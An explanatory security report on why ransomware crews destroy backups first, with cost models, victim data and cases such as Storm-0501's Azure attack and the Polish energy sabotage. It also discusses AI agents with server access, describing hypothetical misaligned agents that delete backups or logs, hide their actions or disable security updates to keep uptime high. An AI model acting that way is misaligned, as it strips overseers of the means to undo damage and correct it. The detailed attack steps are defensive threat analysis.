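# Why attackers destroy backups first, and how to keep recovery systems out of reach of misaligned AI agents

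## Backups, snapshots, logs and the course of a ransomware attack

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that nobody can read them without a key, which the criminals then offer to sell to the victim. An organisation with a good copy of its files somewhere else can refuse and restore them, so ransomware crews usually destroy those copies before they encrypt anything. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly review of break-ins published by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that crews in 2025 systematically targeted backup servers and the systems that control logins and virtual machines. The review draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigation, but it covers only victims who called Mandiant in, and ransomware accounted for 13% of the cases.

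Organisations have meanwhile begun to give AI agents access to the same servers. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks, for example by running commands or calling online services. If an agent pursued an aim nobody had given it, its operators would need backups and logs to undo the damage, as they would after a criminal attack.

### Copies and records

The US standards institute, NIST, defines a backup as "a copy of files and programs made to facilitate recovery if necessary." The definition from SNIA, the storage industry's trade association, is a little stricter. It puts the copy on media that are usually removable and requires the data to be copied in a consistent state. If a bank's database is copied halfway through a £100 transfer between two accounts, the copy may show the money in neither account, and restoring it would reproduce the error.

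A snapshot is a record of a disk, a database or a virtual machine (a whole computer that runs as software on a shared host) at one moment. Many systems can take one quickly because they copy almost nothing at the start. When a program later changes a block of data, the system keeps the old version as well as the new one. To restore the snapshot, it puts the old blocks back. An administrator can take a snapshot every hour and reverse a bad software update in minutes.

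Snapshots save space by sharing unchanged blocks with the live disk, so if the disk fails, both the live data and the snapshots are lost. The account that administers the system can usually delete its snapshots too. MITRE's widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques has an entry for this, *Inhibit System Recovery*, which covers deleting built-in recovery data and switching off the services that help a damaged system recover. Kutscher (2026), in Google's summary of *M-Trends 2026*, describes attackers who encrypt the storage underneath a whole group of virtual machines, disabling them all at once. Any snapshots in that storage would become unusable too.

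Unlike a copy in another folder on the same server, a backup on a different system under a different administrator's account avoids both problems. Some organisations also use storage that prevents deletion, or keep a copy with no network connection.

A log records events on a system, such as who signed in and when, which commands they ran and what they deleted. An ordinary sign-in log can't restore a lost database, but without one it is hard to tell when an intruder arrived, and therefore which backups predate the intrusion. In an Akira ransomware attack that Mandiant investigated, the attackers encrypted most of the victim's virtual servers along with the network logs, and the victim then struggled to establish whether they had stolen data. Logs can also expire before anyone discovers the intrusion. Kutscher describes an espionage tool, BRICKSTORM, that stayed in networks for nearly 400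 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so they would no longer have a record of the break-in.

Recovery systems include the backups, the logs, the keys that decrypt the backups, the software that restores them and clean machines to restore them to. In one of Mandiant's cases, the attackers could not destroy the backup data because its storage did not allow deletion, so they deleted the backup server's configuration instead. The victim could no longer reach the data through the backup software and needed lengthy help from the vendor to begin restoring it.

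### How soon, and how much lost

Organisations plan for recovery by setting a recovery time objective (RTO), which is how soon service must return, and a recovery point objective (RPO), which is how much recent work, measured in time, they can accept losing. TechTarget's *How to establish a recovery time objective RTO* relates the RTO to the availability of a system and the RPO to the usability of its data.

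If a dental clinic copies its appointment book every midnight and its server fails at three in the afternoon, it loses fifteen hours of changes. To meet an RPO of four hours, it would have needed a copy at least every four hours. If the clinic must have the book back by eight the next morning, its RTO is seventeen hours, and a restore that takes two days would not meet it, however recent the copy.

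Both numbers work well for accidents, when the newest copy is normally good. After a break-in, the newest copy may not be safe to restore. Mandiant's median dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery, was nine days for ransomware cases in 2025. A clinic that trusts only a clean copy, meaning a backup from before the break-in, might have to go back nine days, however often it makes copies.

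### From entry to ransom note

Ransomware groups use different tools but tend to work in much the same order. *Protect your organisation against ransomware*, from the New Zealand government's cyber security centre (NCSC), divides an attack into initial access, consolidation and preparation, and impact on the target. The NCSC presents this as the most common course, not as a full account of every attack.

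Attackers get in through a deceptive email or phone call, a guessed password, or a flaw in an internet-facing system. Often another group does this first and hands the access over to the ransomware crew. In 30% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the attackers got in through a foothold that another group had already established, up from 15% the year before. Software flaws accounted for 27% and brute-force password guessing for 20%. Kutscher reports that, across intrusions of all kinds, the median hand-over time between groups fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

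Next the crew collects credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act on a system. A thief with an administrator's credential can do whatever the administrator can. On Windows networks, attackers often use Mimikatz, which extracts password data and login tickets from a machine's memory. Their main target is a domain administrator's account, which controls the machines and user accounts across the network.

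The crew uses each new credential to spread to more machines. It prefers the victim's own administrative tools, such as PowerShell (a Windows command language) and remote desktop, because using them looks like ordinary work, and it often waits until staff have gone home. According to the NCSC, attackers also look for backup servers, security control panels and virtual machine platforms during this phase. Mandiant found attackers reading administrators' consoles and internal documentation to learn where the backups were and how the victim had encrypted them.

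Up to this point, the attackers may have damaged nothing. Now they copy out sensitive data, usually slowly to avoid triggering alarms for large transfers. Then they destroy the backups so that the victim can't simply restore from them, and finally they encrypt the live systems. In one case Mandiant describes, the attackers found passwords for storage systems and cloud accounts in the backup servers' database and used them to wipe millions of backup objects.

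The ransom demand comes last, as a note or a lock screen. Attackers often want two payments, one for the decryption key and another for not publishing the stolen data. Backups do not help against the threat to publish, but the NCSC still advises victims not to pay, since payment does not guarantee that they will get their data back.

In many attacks the ransom note is also the first thing the victim notices. According to Mandiant, 44% of ransomware victims in 2025 learned of the intrusion from the attacker, through the demand or the encryption itself, down from 49% in 2024. Another 41% found evidence on their own, up from 30%, and outsiders such as the police told the remaining 15%. If the attack followed the usual order, the 44% had already lost their backups by the time anyone started to respond. Mandiant's figures don't include how many of the others still had theirs.

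The median dwell time was five days when victims heard from the attacker and twelve when they found the intrusion themselves. The gap is probably due to which intrusions defenders have time to catch, rather than to watchful organisations being slower. An attack that finishes in five days is over before a victim could discover it on day twelve, so the intrusions that victims find themselves tend to be the slower ones.

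Discovering an attack early also carries a risk. The NCSC warns that attackers who realise they are about to lose access often do as much damage as they can first, and it advises defenders to find out how far an intruder has got before removing them.

### What companies let agents do

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. Because the model can only produce text, developers wrap it in software that runs some of its outputs as commands and feeds the results back, repeating this until the task is done. For example, the model might write a command to list the files on a server, receive the list, and then write a command to delete one. Whether the deletion succeeds depends on the credential the software uses to run the command.

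Six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint advice on AI agents in May 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. It also says that organisations often grant permissions too widely at the design stage, for example by letting an email assistant write to any inbox or a calendar bot read everyone's meetings. They do this because an agent that has to stop and ask for permission at every step saves them little work.

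Two of the agencies' scenarios are more relevant to recovery systems. In one, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. A criminal who breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses inherits all of that access, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under the agent's identity. In the other, an agent that installs security patches can write to any file on the company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies consider both scenarios plausible, but they are invented and so aren't evidence of how often such attacks happen.

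### Misaligned, mistaken or misused

The patching agent deleted logs because a person with bad intentions asked it to. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this misuse, which means that a user deliberately directs an AI system to cause harm against its developer's intent. They call it a mistake when the system causes harm without knowing that it will, and misalignment when it knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. They use "knowingly" broadly, so misalignment need not involve deception. It includes a harmful bias that training has made instinctive, and even a model that training has taught to honestly believe that some harmful act is good.

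The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners define misalignment more broadly than Shah and colleagues do. Their examples of goal misalignment include an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. They also include agents that misread an ambiguous instruction, which Shah and colleagues would usually class as a mistake. For recovery systems, the most useful definition lies between the two and counts an agent as misaligned if it pursues aims its developers or operators did not intend. This includes the uptime agent, which pursues a number instead of what its operators wanted, but excludes an agent that has the right aim and gets a fact wrong.

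An AI agent might delete a company's only backup for several reasons. A criminal may have planted an instruction in a document that the agent read. The agent may have been asked to free some disk space and mistaken the backup folder for temporary files. Or it may have deleted the backup because a restore would have reversed something it was trying to bring about. In all three cases, the log could show the same valid command, issued under the agent's own credential.

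The agent that confused two folders has no reason to look for a second copy or hide what it did, but an agent that wanted the backup gone might well look for that copy. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most errors like the folder mix-up. Against misalignment, they propose treating the AI as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring it closely. They also point out that the cases can overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a criminal's help.

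A misaligned agent with access to the servers is in a similar position to a ransomware crew that has already broken in, so the order in which crews work may help defenders contain such an agent. The comparison could hold for the middle of an attack, when the attacker finds the backups and destroys them, although crews do this for money and an agent would need some other reason. The comparison is weakest at the beginning and end. A crew has to break in, steal credentials and spread, and each step gives defenders a chance to notice. An agent with an administrator's credential can skip those steps. A crew must also reveal itself eventually to get paid. An agent that does not want a ransom would have no reason to send a note, which would remove the most common way victims now learn of an attack.

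## Estimating what an attacker gains by destroying backups

A company whose files a ransomware crew has encrypted can recover with the criminals' key or without it, and each route has a cost. The most the company should pay for the key is the difference:

*maximum ransom = cost of recovering without paying − cost of recovering after paying*

If the difference is zero or less, the key is worth nothing to the company. Destroying the backups raises the cost of recovering without the key but barely changes the cost of recovering with it, so the maximum rises.

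Suppose a company loses $0.5 million for every day its systems are down. It could restore from backups in 3 days. If it paid the ransom, recovery would take 10 days, because staff would have to run the criminals' decryption tool on every machine and check the results. Rebuilding without backups or a decryption key would take 30 days.

| | Cost without paying | Cost after paying | Most the company should pay |
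|---|---|---|---|
| Backups intact | $1.5 million (3 days) | $5 million (10 days) | Nothing |
| Backups destroyed | $15 million (30 days) | $5 million (10 days) | $10 million |

If its backups are intact, the company would lose $3.5 million more by using the decryption key than by restoring from them, even if the key were free. The key becomes worth $10 million to the company once the backups are destroyed, because it then saves 20 days of downtime.

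The $10 million is a ceiling, because the company may bargain and can't pay more than it can raise. But attackers do try to find out how much a victim can pay. *Inside LockBit* (2025) analyses leaked negotiations in which members of the LockBit ransomware group cited victims' bank balances and insurance contracts, which the group had read in the stolen files.

The result also depends on how well the backups work. If the restore took 14 days instead of 3, it would cost $7 million, and the company should pay up to $2 million even with its backups intact. If the attackers missed one copy that was a month old, and re-creating the lost month of work cost $6 million, recovery without the key would cost $7.5 million, and the ceiling would be $2.5 million.

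The decryption key may also fail. A company that has lost its backups and thinks the key has an 80% chance of working should offer at most $8 million, because there is a 20% chance that it would pay and still have to rebuild.

### Why the backups go first

Encryption reveals the attack, and the victim can then disconnect the backup server and change its passwords. The encryption may attract attention even before it finishes, because it uses a lot of processing power and can trigger alerts, according to Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026). Coveware helps victims respond to extortion, and its owner, Veeam, sells backup software.

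If the crew in the example encrypted first, and the company then had a 50% chance of disconnecting its backups in time, the expected ceiling would fall from $10 million to $5 million. Deleting the backups first avoids that risk, because the business keeps running as usual and few people look at a backup until they need one.

Deleting backups can set off an alarm as well. If someone notices before encryption starts, the company can still copy its live data somewhere safe, so the crew gains little. Many organisations also run nightly backup jobs, which would either replace the missing copies or fail visibly. A crew therefore has good reason to start encrypting soon after deleting the backups.

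### Ransomware as a game

In *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017), Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags built what they believe was the first game-theoretic model of ransomware, meaning one in which each side's best choice depends on what the other side does. Organisations choose how much effort to put into backups, while the attacker chooses how hard to attack and what ransom to demand. Organisations that fall victim then decide whether to pay.

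They write L for the damage that permanent data loss would do and b for backup effort, which they mainly interpret as how often an organisation makes copies. More frequent copies leave less recent work unprotected, so a victim that refuses to pay loses L/b. A victim that pays loses the ransom, r, instead. All the other costs are the same either way and cancel out, so the victim pays only if

*r ≤ L/b*

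If L is $6 million, an organisation with a backup effort of 2 would pay at most $3 million, and one with an effort of 6 would pay at most $1 million.

This is a version of the formula above, but it leaves out downtime. Laszka and colleagues assume that the interruption costs the same whether or not the victim pays, whereas in the worked example downtime accounts for the whole difference.

The attacker in their model can't affect the backups either, but they suggest in a footnote that b could stand for how sophisticated the backups are, such as whether they have an air gap (no network connection to the systems they protect). That sophistication affects how likely the backups are to survive. If so, an attacker who gets into the backups effectively lowers b, which makes the victim willing to pay more.

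Laszka and colleagues also ran the model with 100 identical organisations. When backups were cheap, organisations made so many that ransoms would not have covered the attacker's expenses, and the attacker stayed away. At somewhat higher prices, each organisation cut back on backups and the attacks resumed, although the organisations would have done better if they had all agreed to keep spending. The exact thresholds mean little because the costs are invented. The more general result is that good backups at one organisation can help protect others by making the crime less profitable.

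*To Pay or Not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) treats ransomware as a form of kidnapping, and *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (Galinkin, 2021) reviews this line of research. A kidnapper has leverage because the family has no other way to get the hostage back. A ransomware victim may have backups, but attackers who destroy them regain that leverage. Payment may also encourage further crimes. Laszka and colleagues cite research which found that concessions to terrorist kidnappers led to substantially more kidnappings, and they expect something similar with ransomware.

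### What victims report

In *The Impact Of Compromised Backups On Ransomware Outcomes* (2024), the security company Sophos tried to measure the effect of losing backups. The research agency Vanson Bourne surveyed 2,974 IT and security staff in 14 countries, all from organisations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Of these, 94% said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups. The attackers succeeded in 57% of those attempts, so they compromised backups at just over half of all the organisations.

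Among organisations whose backups were compromised, 67% paid to recover their data, compared with 36% of those whose backups were not. The median demand was $2.3 million when attackers had compromised the backups and $1 million when they had not. Sophos thinks criminals ask for more when they believe they are in a stronger position. That would fit the formula, but Sophos does not report adjusting for company size, which also affects demands.

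The gap between 67% and 36% probably overstates what attackers gain by destroying backups. An organisation with weak security is more likely to lose its backups and to fare badly in other ways. In the same survey, attackers encrypted data at 85% of the organisations with compromised backups and 52% of the others. Sophos suggests that weaker overall defences may explain the difference.

Sophos also has a commercial interest in the answer, and its paper ends by advertising a service that protects backups. Because every respondent had been attacked, the survey can't show whether good backups make an attack less likely.

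The 36% is also hard to explain with the formula, under which a company that can restore quickly should pay nothing. Some of these companies may have had slow or incomplete backups, and some may have paid to stop the criminals from publishing stolen files.

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 victims in 17 countries, gives no figure for attempts on backups, so it doesn't update the 94%, which is now more than two years old. Among the 1,214 organisations whose data attackers encrypted, 66% used backups to recover, up from 54% a year earlier, and 48% paid the ransom and got data back. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and the two shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% must have done both.

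### What Dutch case files add

*Ransomware Economics* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) combines attacks reported to the Dutch police between 2019 and 2022 with cases from a company that helps victims respond, so it doesn't rely on a survey commissioned by a security vendor. Removing duplicates, failed attacks and attacks on individuals left 481 cases. The amount paid, including zero, was known in 430 of these, and 28% of those victims had paid. The table covers the cases in which the state of the backups was also known.

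| State of the backups | Victims | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| No backups | 104 | 27% |
| Backups, but nothing recoverable | 78 | 58% |
| Partly recoverable | 87 | 28% |
| Fully recoverable | 122 | 11% |

Victims with no backups paid much less often than victims whose backups had failed. Meurs and colleagues suggest this is because companies with valuable data are more likely to back it up. If so, the best estimate of an attacker's gain comes from comparing only companies that had backups. Of those that could recover nothing, 58% paid, compared with 11% of those that could recover everything. The categories don't separate backups that attackers destroyed from backups that failed for other reasons, but the victim's bargaining position is much the same either way.

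Meurs and colleagues then fitted a two-part statistical model to the 382 cases with complete data to estimate whether a victim paid and how much. The model adjusts for the victim's revenue and insurance, the year, any data theft, and whether the case came from the police or the response company. After these adjustments, the odds of paying were 27.4 times lower for victims with fully recoverable backups than for victims with none.

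The University of Twente's *Ransomware UT PhD offers new insights on size willingness to pay*, an announcement of Meurs's 2025 dissertation, describes this as "27 times less likely", but the factor applies to the odds of paying, which are the chance of paying divided by the chance of not paying. For a victim with a 50% chance of paying, dividing the odds by 27.4 would lower that chance to about 3.5%, making payment about 14 times less likely. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 90 for the odds factor.

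In the Dutch data, recoverable backups had no clear effect on how much victims paid once they had decided to pay, but Sophos found that the median payment was almost twice as high when attackers had compromised the backups. The Dutch result may be because the companies that pay despite having recoverable backups are those with the slowest restores or the most sensitive files, so they have reason to pay a lot.

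The Dutch study also has weaknesses. One person classified all the cases, most of the victims were in the Netherlands, and the model doesn't account for the quality of victims' security. Victims who hired help were also more likely to pay. Of those known only to the response company, 52% paid, compared with 21% of those known only to the police. Still, the police don't sell backup software, and the difference they recorded between victims who could and couldn't restore is larger than the one in Sophos's survey. Losing backups probably makes victims more willing to pay, but neither study establishes exactly how much.

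### When the criminals have stolen the data too

Backups are no defence against a threat to publish stolen files. Laszka and colleagues found in 2017 that backups could deter ransomware but not data theft. If theft alone earned criminals enough, they would have little reason to destroy backups.

Payment can't guarantee silence. At best it makes publication less likely, so the formula needs a second term:

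*maximum ransom = value of the key + (harm from publication × reduction in its probability)*

The key is worth the difference in recovery costs from the original formula. If that difference is negative, the key is worth zero, because a company that pays for silence can still restore from its own backups.

Suppose publication of the stolen data would cost the company in the example $4 million, and paying would reduce the chance of publication from 90% to 40%. That reduction is worth $2 million, so the company should pay up to $2 million with its backups intact and up to $12 million without them. Destroying the backups still adds $10 million to the most the company should pay, as it did before the theft.

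Data theft therefore does not make backups a less valuable target for a crew that also encrypts. A crew that only steals data has no need to touch the backups. It avoids the alerts that encryption might trigger, but settles for a smaller sum. A crew can also copy the data out and delete both the originals and the backups, as the group known as Storm-0501 did in a cloud attack in 2025. The victim is then left trying to buy back the only remaining copy.

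The value of paying criminals to keep an attack secret depends on whether they keep their promises. A victim can test a decryption key immediately but cannot check whether a thief has deleted every copy of a file. When police broke into LockBit's systems in 2024, they found data from victims who had paid, although the group had promised to delete it. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes another gang's leaked chat logs, which identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret.

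Victims seem to have learned from such cases. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes the gang CL0P, which steals data from many companies at once through flaws in shared software, without encrypting anything. Coveware estimates that about 25% of victims paid in CL0P's first such campaign, in 2021, close to 20% in one in early 2023, and about 2.5% in a much larger one a few months later. Coveware recorded no payments in the 2024 campaign.

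Coveware's wider caseload allows a rough test of the formula. If a promise not to publish stolen data is usually worth less to victims than a decryption key, victims of data theft alone should pay less often than victims in general. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* gives Coveware's figures for the third quarter of 2025, and Coveware's own reports give the figures for later quarters.

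| Quarter | Share of all victims that paid | Share of theft-only victims that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 23% | 19% |
| Q4 2025 | 20% | about 25% |
| Q2 2026 | 19% | 15% |

Coveware says that encryption has always been more effective than data theft alone at making victims pay, but in its figures for the fourth quarter of 2025, victims of theft alone paid more often. Encryption featured in 68% of that quarter's cases. If the rest all involved theft alone, only about 18% of the victims in encryption cases paid. Coveware does not say how many cases these percentages are based on, so the reversal may be due to chance.

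Better backups could also produce this pattern. Encryption cases include victims who can restore their data, and under the formula those victims have no reason to buy a key. As more companies keep usable backups, the payment rate in encryption cases should fall, even if victims who cannot restore are as willing to pay as before. A fairer test would compare theft-only victims with encryption victims who could not restore, but Coveware does not publish that split.

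The evidence on payment size is also mixed. In late 2025, Coveware linked the largest payments to victims who could end the disruption only with a decryption key. In the second quarter of 2026, the average payment nearly tripled to $1.9 million, largely because one gang stole confidential files from law firms and threatened to release them. Meurs and colleagues found that data theft had no clear effect on whether a victim paid, but was associated with payments 4.4 times as large (5.5 times in the abstract). Keeping stolen data private seems to be worth little to most companies, though it can be worth more to a law firm than a decryption key.

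### Fewer payments, but not fewer attacks

The share of Coveware's clients that paid a ransom fell from 36% in the second quarter of 2024 to 19% two years later, then rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports a similar fall at the security firm GuidePoint. Just under 21% of its negotiation clients, about six out of 29, paid in the third quarter of 2026, down from 50% a year earlier.

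These rates are less than half the 48% that Sophos found in 2026, partly because Sophos counted only organisations whose data the attackers had encrypted, while Coveware's rate includes cases where they only stole data. The samples also differ, and Coveware warns that its cases do not represent the whole market. The overall payment rate is therefore quite uncertain.

The sources also disagree about how common theft without encryption is. In Sophos's 2026 survey, only 2% of attacks were extortion without encryption, while attackers encrypted data in 56%. Coveware describes a decisive shift towards theft alone in its own cases. Sophos surveyed companies that said ransomware had hit them, and some victims of theft alone may not call it ransomware.

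Lower payment rates have not reduced the number of attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, reports that gangs named 2,830 victims on their leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total on record. This count is an imperfect measure of attacks because gangs use the sites to pressure victims who haven't paid, so a fall in payments could itself lengthen the lists.

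A lower payment rate does not necessarily reduce criminals' income either. Multiplying Coveware's payment rate by its average payment gives about $118,000 per case in the last quarter of 2025 and $357,000 in the second quarter of 2026, although a few very large payments account for much of the rise.

Coveware expects poor returns from data theft to push some gangs back to simpler, more disruptive attacks. If they return to encryption, they will again have to deal with victims' backups. In its report on late 2025, Coveware found that attackers were still destroying backups to increase pressure during negotiations.

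## Tracing how attackers reach backups and disable recovery

Most organisations keep several kinds of recovery copy, and if attackers miss one, the victim may have no reason to pay a ransom. MITRE's catalogue entry T1490 lists 56 groups, malicious programs and campaigns that have deleted recovery data or switched off recovery features. It covers six main kinds of target.

| Target | Normal purpose | What attackers do |
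|---|---|---|
| Built-in operating-system copies | Windows can keep earlier versions of files on the same disk, called shadow copies, and can repair itself if it fails to start | Delete the copies and switch off the repair |
| Backup catalogues | An index of which backups exist | Delete the index, which makes the backups harder to restore even if they are intact |
| Virtual-machine snapshots | Return a whole machine to an earlier moment | Delete or encrypt them |
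| Network-attached copies | Backups on shared storage, or in folders that sync with a cloud service | Delete them over the same connection |
| Cloud versioning and backup policies | Keep old versions of files and make new copies on a schedule | Switch both off, then delete the existing copies |
| Spare software for network devices | Lets a router or switch start again after a fault | Erase it and restart the device |

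Most of the catalogue's 56 entries concern Windows shadow copies. Ransomware often deletes these automatically, and one program, Maze, tried to do so both before and after encrypting. Only one entry, on the group Storm-0501, describes attackers deleting cloud backups. The catalogue probably understates how often that happens, because analysts can take apart a captured program to learn what it does, but an attacker who deletes backups from an administrator's console leaves no program to examine.

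Investigators who visit victims see more of this manual work. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers targeted the systems that run virtual machines in about 43% of the ransomware intrusions Mandiant handled in 2025, up from 29% in 2024. In one case, Mandiant found that attackers had enabled an administrator account on the victim's network storage devices and changed the passwords. They stole the most important data and then encrypted it in place, which also destroyed the local recovery copy.

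### Storm-0501's attack on a cloud

In August 2025, Microsoft published a detailed account of one of Storm-0501's attacks. The victim was a large company with several subsidiaries, each with its own directory of Windows accounts. The company also had several separate environments, called tenants, in Microsoft's cloud. Only one tenant had Microsoft's software for detecting attacks on individual machines, so much of the network was unmonitored.

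At the start of Microsoft's description, the attackers already had administrator powers over one of the Windows directories. They reached the cloud through a server that copies accounts and passwords from a company's own directory to its cloud directory, so that staff can use one login for both. They used the server's account to list the cloud's users, roles and resources. They then tried to sign in as several privileged users, apparently with the right passwords, but failed because the cloud also required a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

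The attackers moved to another subsidiary's directory and searched again. They found an account with the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in the cloud directory. The account belonged to software, and nobody had registered a second proof of identity for it. The attackers reset its password in the subsidiary's directory, and the synchronisation server copied the new password to the cloud. They then signed in and, when prompted to register a second proof, registered their own.

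The company also let administrators sign in only from machines enrolled in both directories. After several failed attempts, the attackers found a server that qualified. They then added their own tenant to the list of organisations that the company's cloud trusted, which let them sign back in as almost any user. Finally, they gave themselves the Owner role over the company's resources in Azure, the part of Microsoft's cloud that held its data.

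With the Owner role in Azure, the Storm-0501 attackers mapped the company's files, backups and the protections on them. They opened private storage to the internet and copied the data out. Then they started deleting snapshots, restore points, backup containers and storage accounts, which hold the files. Microsoft says storage accounts were the main target in every Storm-0501 attack on Azure that it has investigated.

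Some of the deletions failed because the company had protected its data with resource locks, which block the deletion of whatever they cover, and immutability policies, which stop anyone from changing or deleting stored files. The attackers then removed several of the locks and some of the policies, and continued deleting.

The attackers tried to encrypt the data they still could not delete. They created a new key in the victim's own cloud and set the storage to use it, but anyone with the right permissions could still read the files, so the attackers deleted the key. Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default, so the victim should still have been able to recover the encrypted data. The attackers sent the ransom demand through Microsoft Teams from an account they had taken over.

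Microsoft does not report how long any of this took, whether the victim paid or how much data it recovered. Sherrod DeGrippo, Microsoft's director of threat intelligence strategy, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Actor Deletes Data and Backups Post-Exfiltration on Azure* that other attackers would probably adopt the technique.

### Which protections held

The second proof of identity worked for the privileged users who had registered one. It failed for the software account because the first person to sign in with the new password could register one.

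The resource locks failed because the Owner role can remove them. A lock helps prevent an administrator from deleting the wrong folder by accident, because it has to be removed first, but it does little against an intruder who has the same role and can remove it too.

Immutability policies did better, though not all of them survived. Azure lets administrators delete unlocked policies, which may explain why some survived and others didn't, but Microsoft does not say so.

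The 90-day recovery period for deleted keys also worked, though it might not have against a more thorough attacker. Microsoft advises customers to turn on purge protection, which prevents anyone from permanently erasing a deleted key before the period ends. Without it, an account with enough permissions can erase the key immediately.

A company can therefore learn more by asking who can switch off each protection than by counting its protections. If the administrator who can delete the data can also switch off the protection, it will probably delay an intruder by only a few minutes. It also helps to ask who can become that administrator. Storm-0501's entry point, the synchronisation server, had no permission to delete backups, but it could pass a new password to an account that could make itself Owner, and the Owner could delete almost everything.

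### The account that manages the backups

Every deletion in the Storm-0501 case was an ordinary Azure operation by an account with permission to perform it. Attacks on companies' own servers often work the same way. According to Sadayappan and colleagues, gaining a highly privileged account is a critical step for ransomware crews because it lets them disable antivirus software, delete backups and spread the ransomware. In about 85% of the intrusions the researchers studied, attackers moved between machines using Windows remote desktop, with accounts they had stolen or created.

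Attackers can get such accounts from the backup software itself, which needs passwords for the systems it copies and often stores them. In about 10% of the intrusions, attackers tried to collect credentials from Veeam Backup & Replication, a widely used product. That figure covers only one product, so it doesn't show how often attackers obtain backup credentials overall.

Companies sometimes make this easier by linking many systems to one directory. Mandiant describes a common arrangement in which every member of a certain Windows group automatically becomes an administrator of all the machines that host virtual servers. Attackers added an account they controlled to the group, then turned off the hosts' firewalls and installed ransomware on dozens of them. If a backup system takes its administrators from the same directory, an intruder who controls the directory can control the backups too.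 Mandiant therefore recommends separating backup systems from the corporate directory.

Sadayappan and colleagues found that some attackers had got in through flaws in Veritas Backup Exec, a backup product. In one case, attackers used a flaw to gain administrator access to a virtual-machine host. A flaw typically gives an attacker access to a system or more privileges on it, and the attacker can then delete the backups with the system's normal functions. Fixing flaws promptly keeps some intruders out, but it doesn't limit what an intruder can do with a stolen administrator account.

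Storm-0501 took over an account that belonged to software, as AI agents' accounts often do. An agent with the same role would start with the access that Storm-0501 had to search for.

### Destruction without a ransom

Some attackers destroy recovery systems without seeking a ransom. On 29 December 2025, during snow and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson. The team's head, Marcin Dudek, told the Associated Press that earlier incidents in Poland had been ransomware, but that this time "the motivation was just destruction", according to European Interest's *In 2025, Poland saw a rise in cyberattacks*.

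CERT Polska attributes the attacks to a group called Static Tundra, which The Hacker News (2026) links to Russia's security service, the FSB. The security companies ESET and Dragos attribute them with moderate confidence to Sandworm, another Russian state group.

A saboteur gains from the damage itself, which grows with every day that recovery takes. If an outage costs $0.5 million a day, an attacker who extends it from 3 days to 30 adds $13.5 million in damage. A saboteur can therefore have as much reason as a ransomware crew to prevent a restore, and does not need to keep a key or a copy for recovering the data.

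In the attack on the wind and solar farms, the attackers loaded corrupted software onto controllers, which then restarted endlessly. They also reset the devices that connected older equipment to the network, changed their passwords and gave them unreachable network addresses. The reset alone would probably have cut the connection, and CERT Polska concludes that the attackers changed the passwords and addresses to slow the repair. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

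At the large heating plant, the attackers released a wiper, a program that permanently destroys files. The plant's security software had planted canary files, decoys that trigger an alert when changed. It stopped the wiper on more than 100 machines where it had already started, and blocked a modified version later that day. The attackers separately overwrote parts of some server disks with random data. A different wiper, used at the manufacturing company, was set to overwrite certain file types, including several backup and virtual-disk formats. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote most of this second wiper.

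MITRE also records that the attackers deleted Windows shadow copies. CERT Polska describes them making a shadow copy to steal password data from it, and applies the T1490 label to the changed network addresses instead. The attackers may therefore have deleted the copies to clean up after the theft rather than to prevent recovery.

In August 2026, CERT Polska disclosed that a second, smaller heating plant was also attacked on 29 December 2025. According to its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the attackers stopped the plant's industrial controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. The outage was short, and none of the plant's roughly 50,000 heating customers lost supply.

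The backups worked because they included the controllers' programs, which an ordinary copy of the company's documents would have missed. But resetting the controllers erased their logs. The staff also started the repair at about 7:30 in the morning, and the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. For more than two and a half hours, they could have attacked the restored machines again.

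### Warning signs and the time they leave

The table lists the main warning signs in the order they would usually appear. The times come from a few cases and are only a rough guide.

| Warning sign | Evidence on timing | Time left to protect the backups |
|---|---|---|
| Password theft or unusual sign-ins | Five to nine months before the attack on the large Polish plant | Days to months |
| Network scanning and searches for important systems | First seen 11 days before the attack on the smaller plant | Days, if the attacker is patient |
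| A new administrator or newly trusted organisation | Ransomware crews often gain administrative control within hours of entry | Perhaps only hours |
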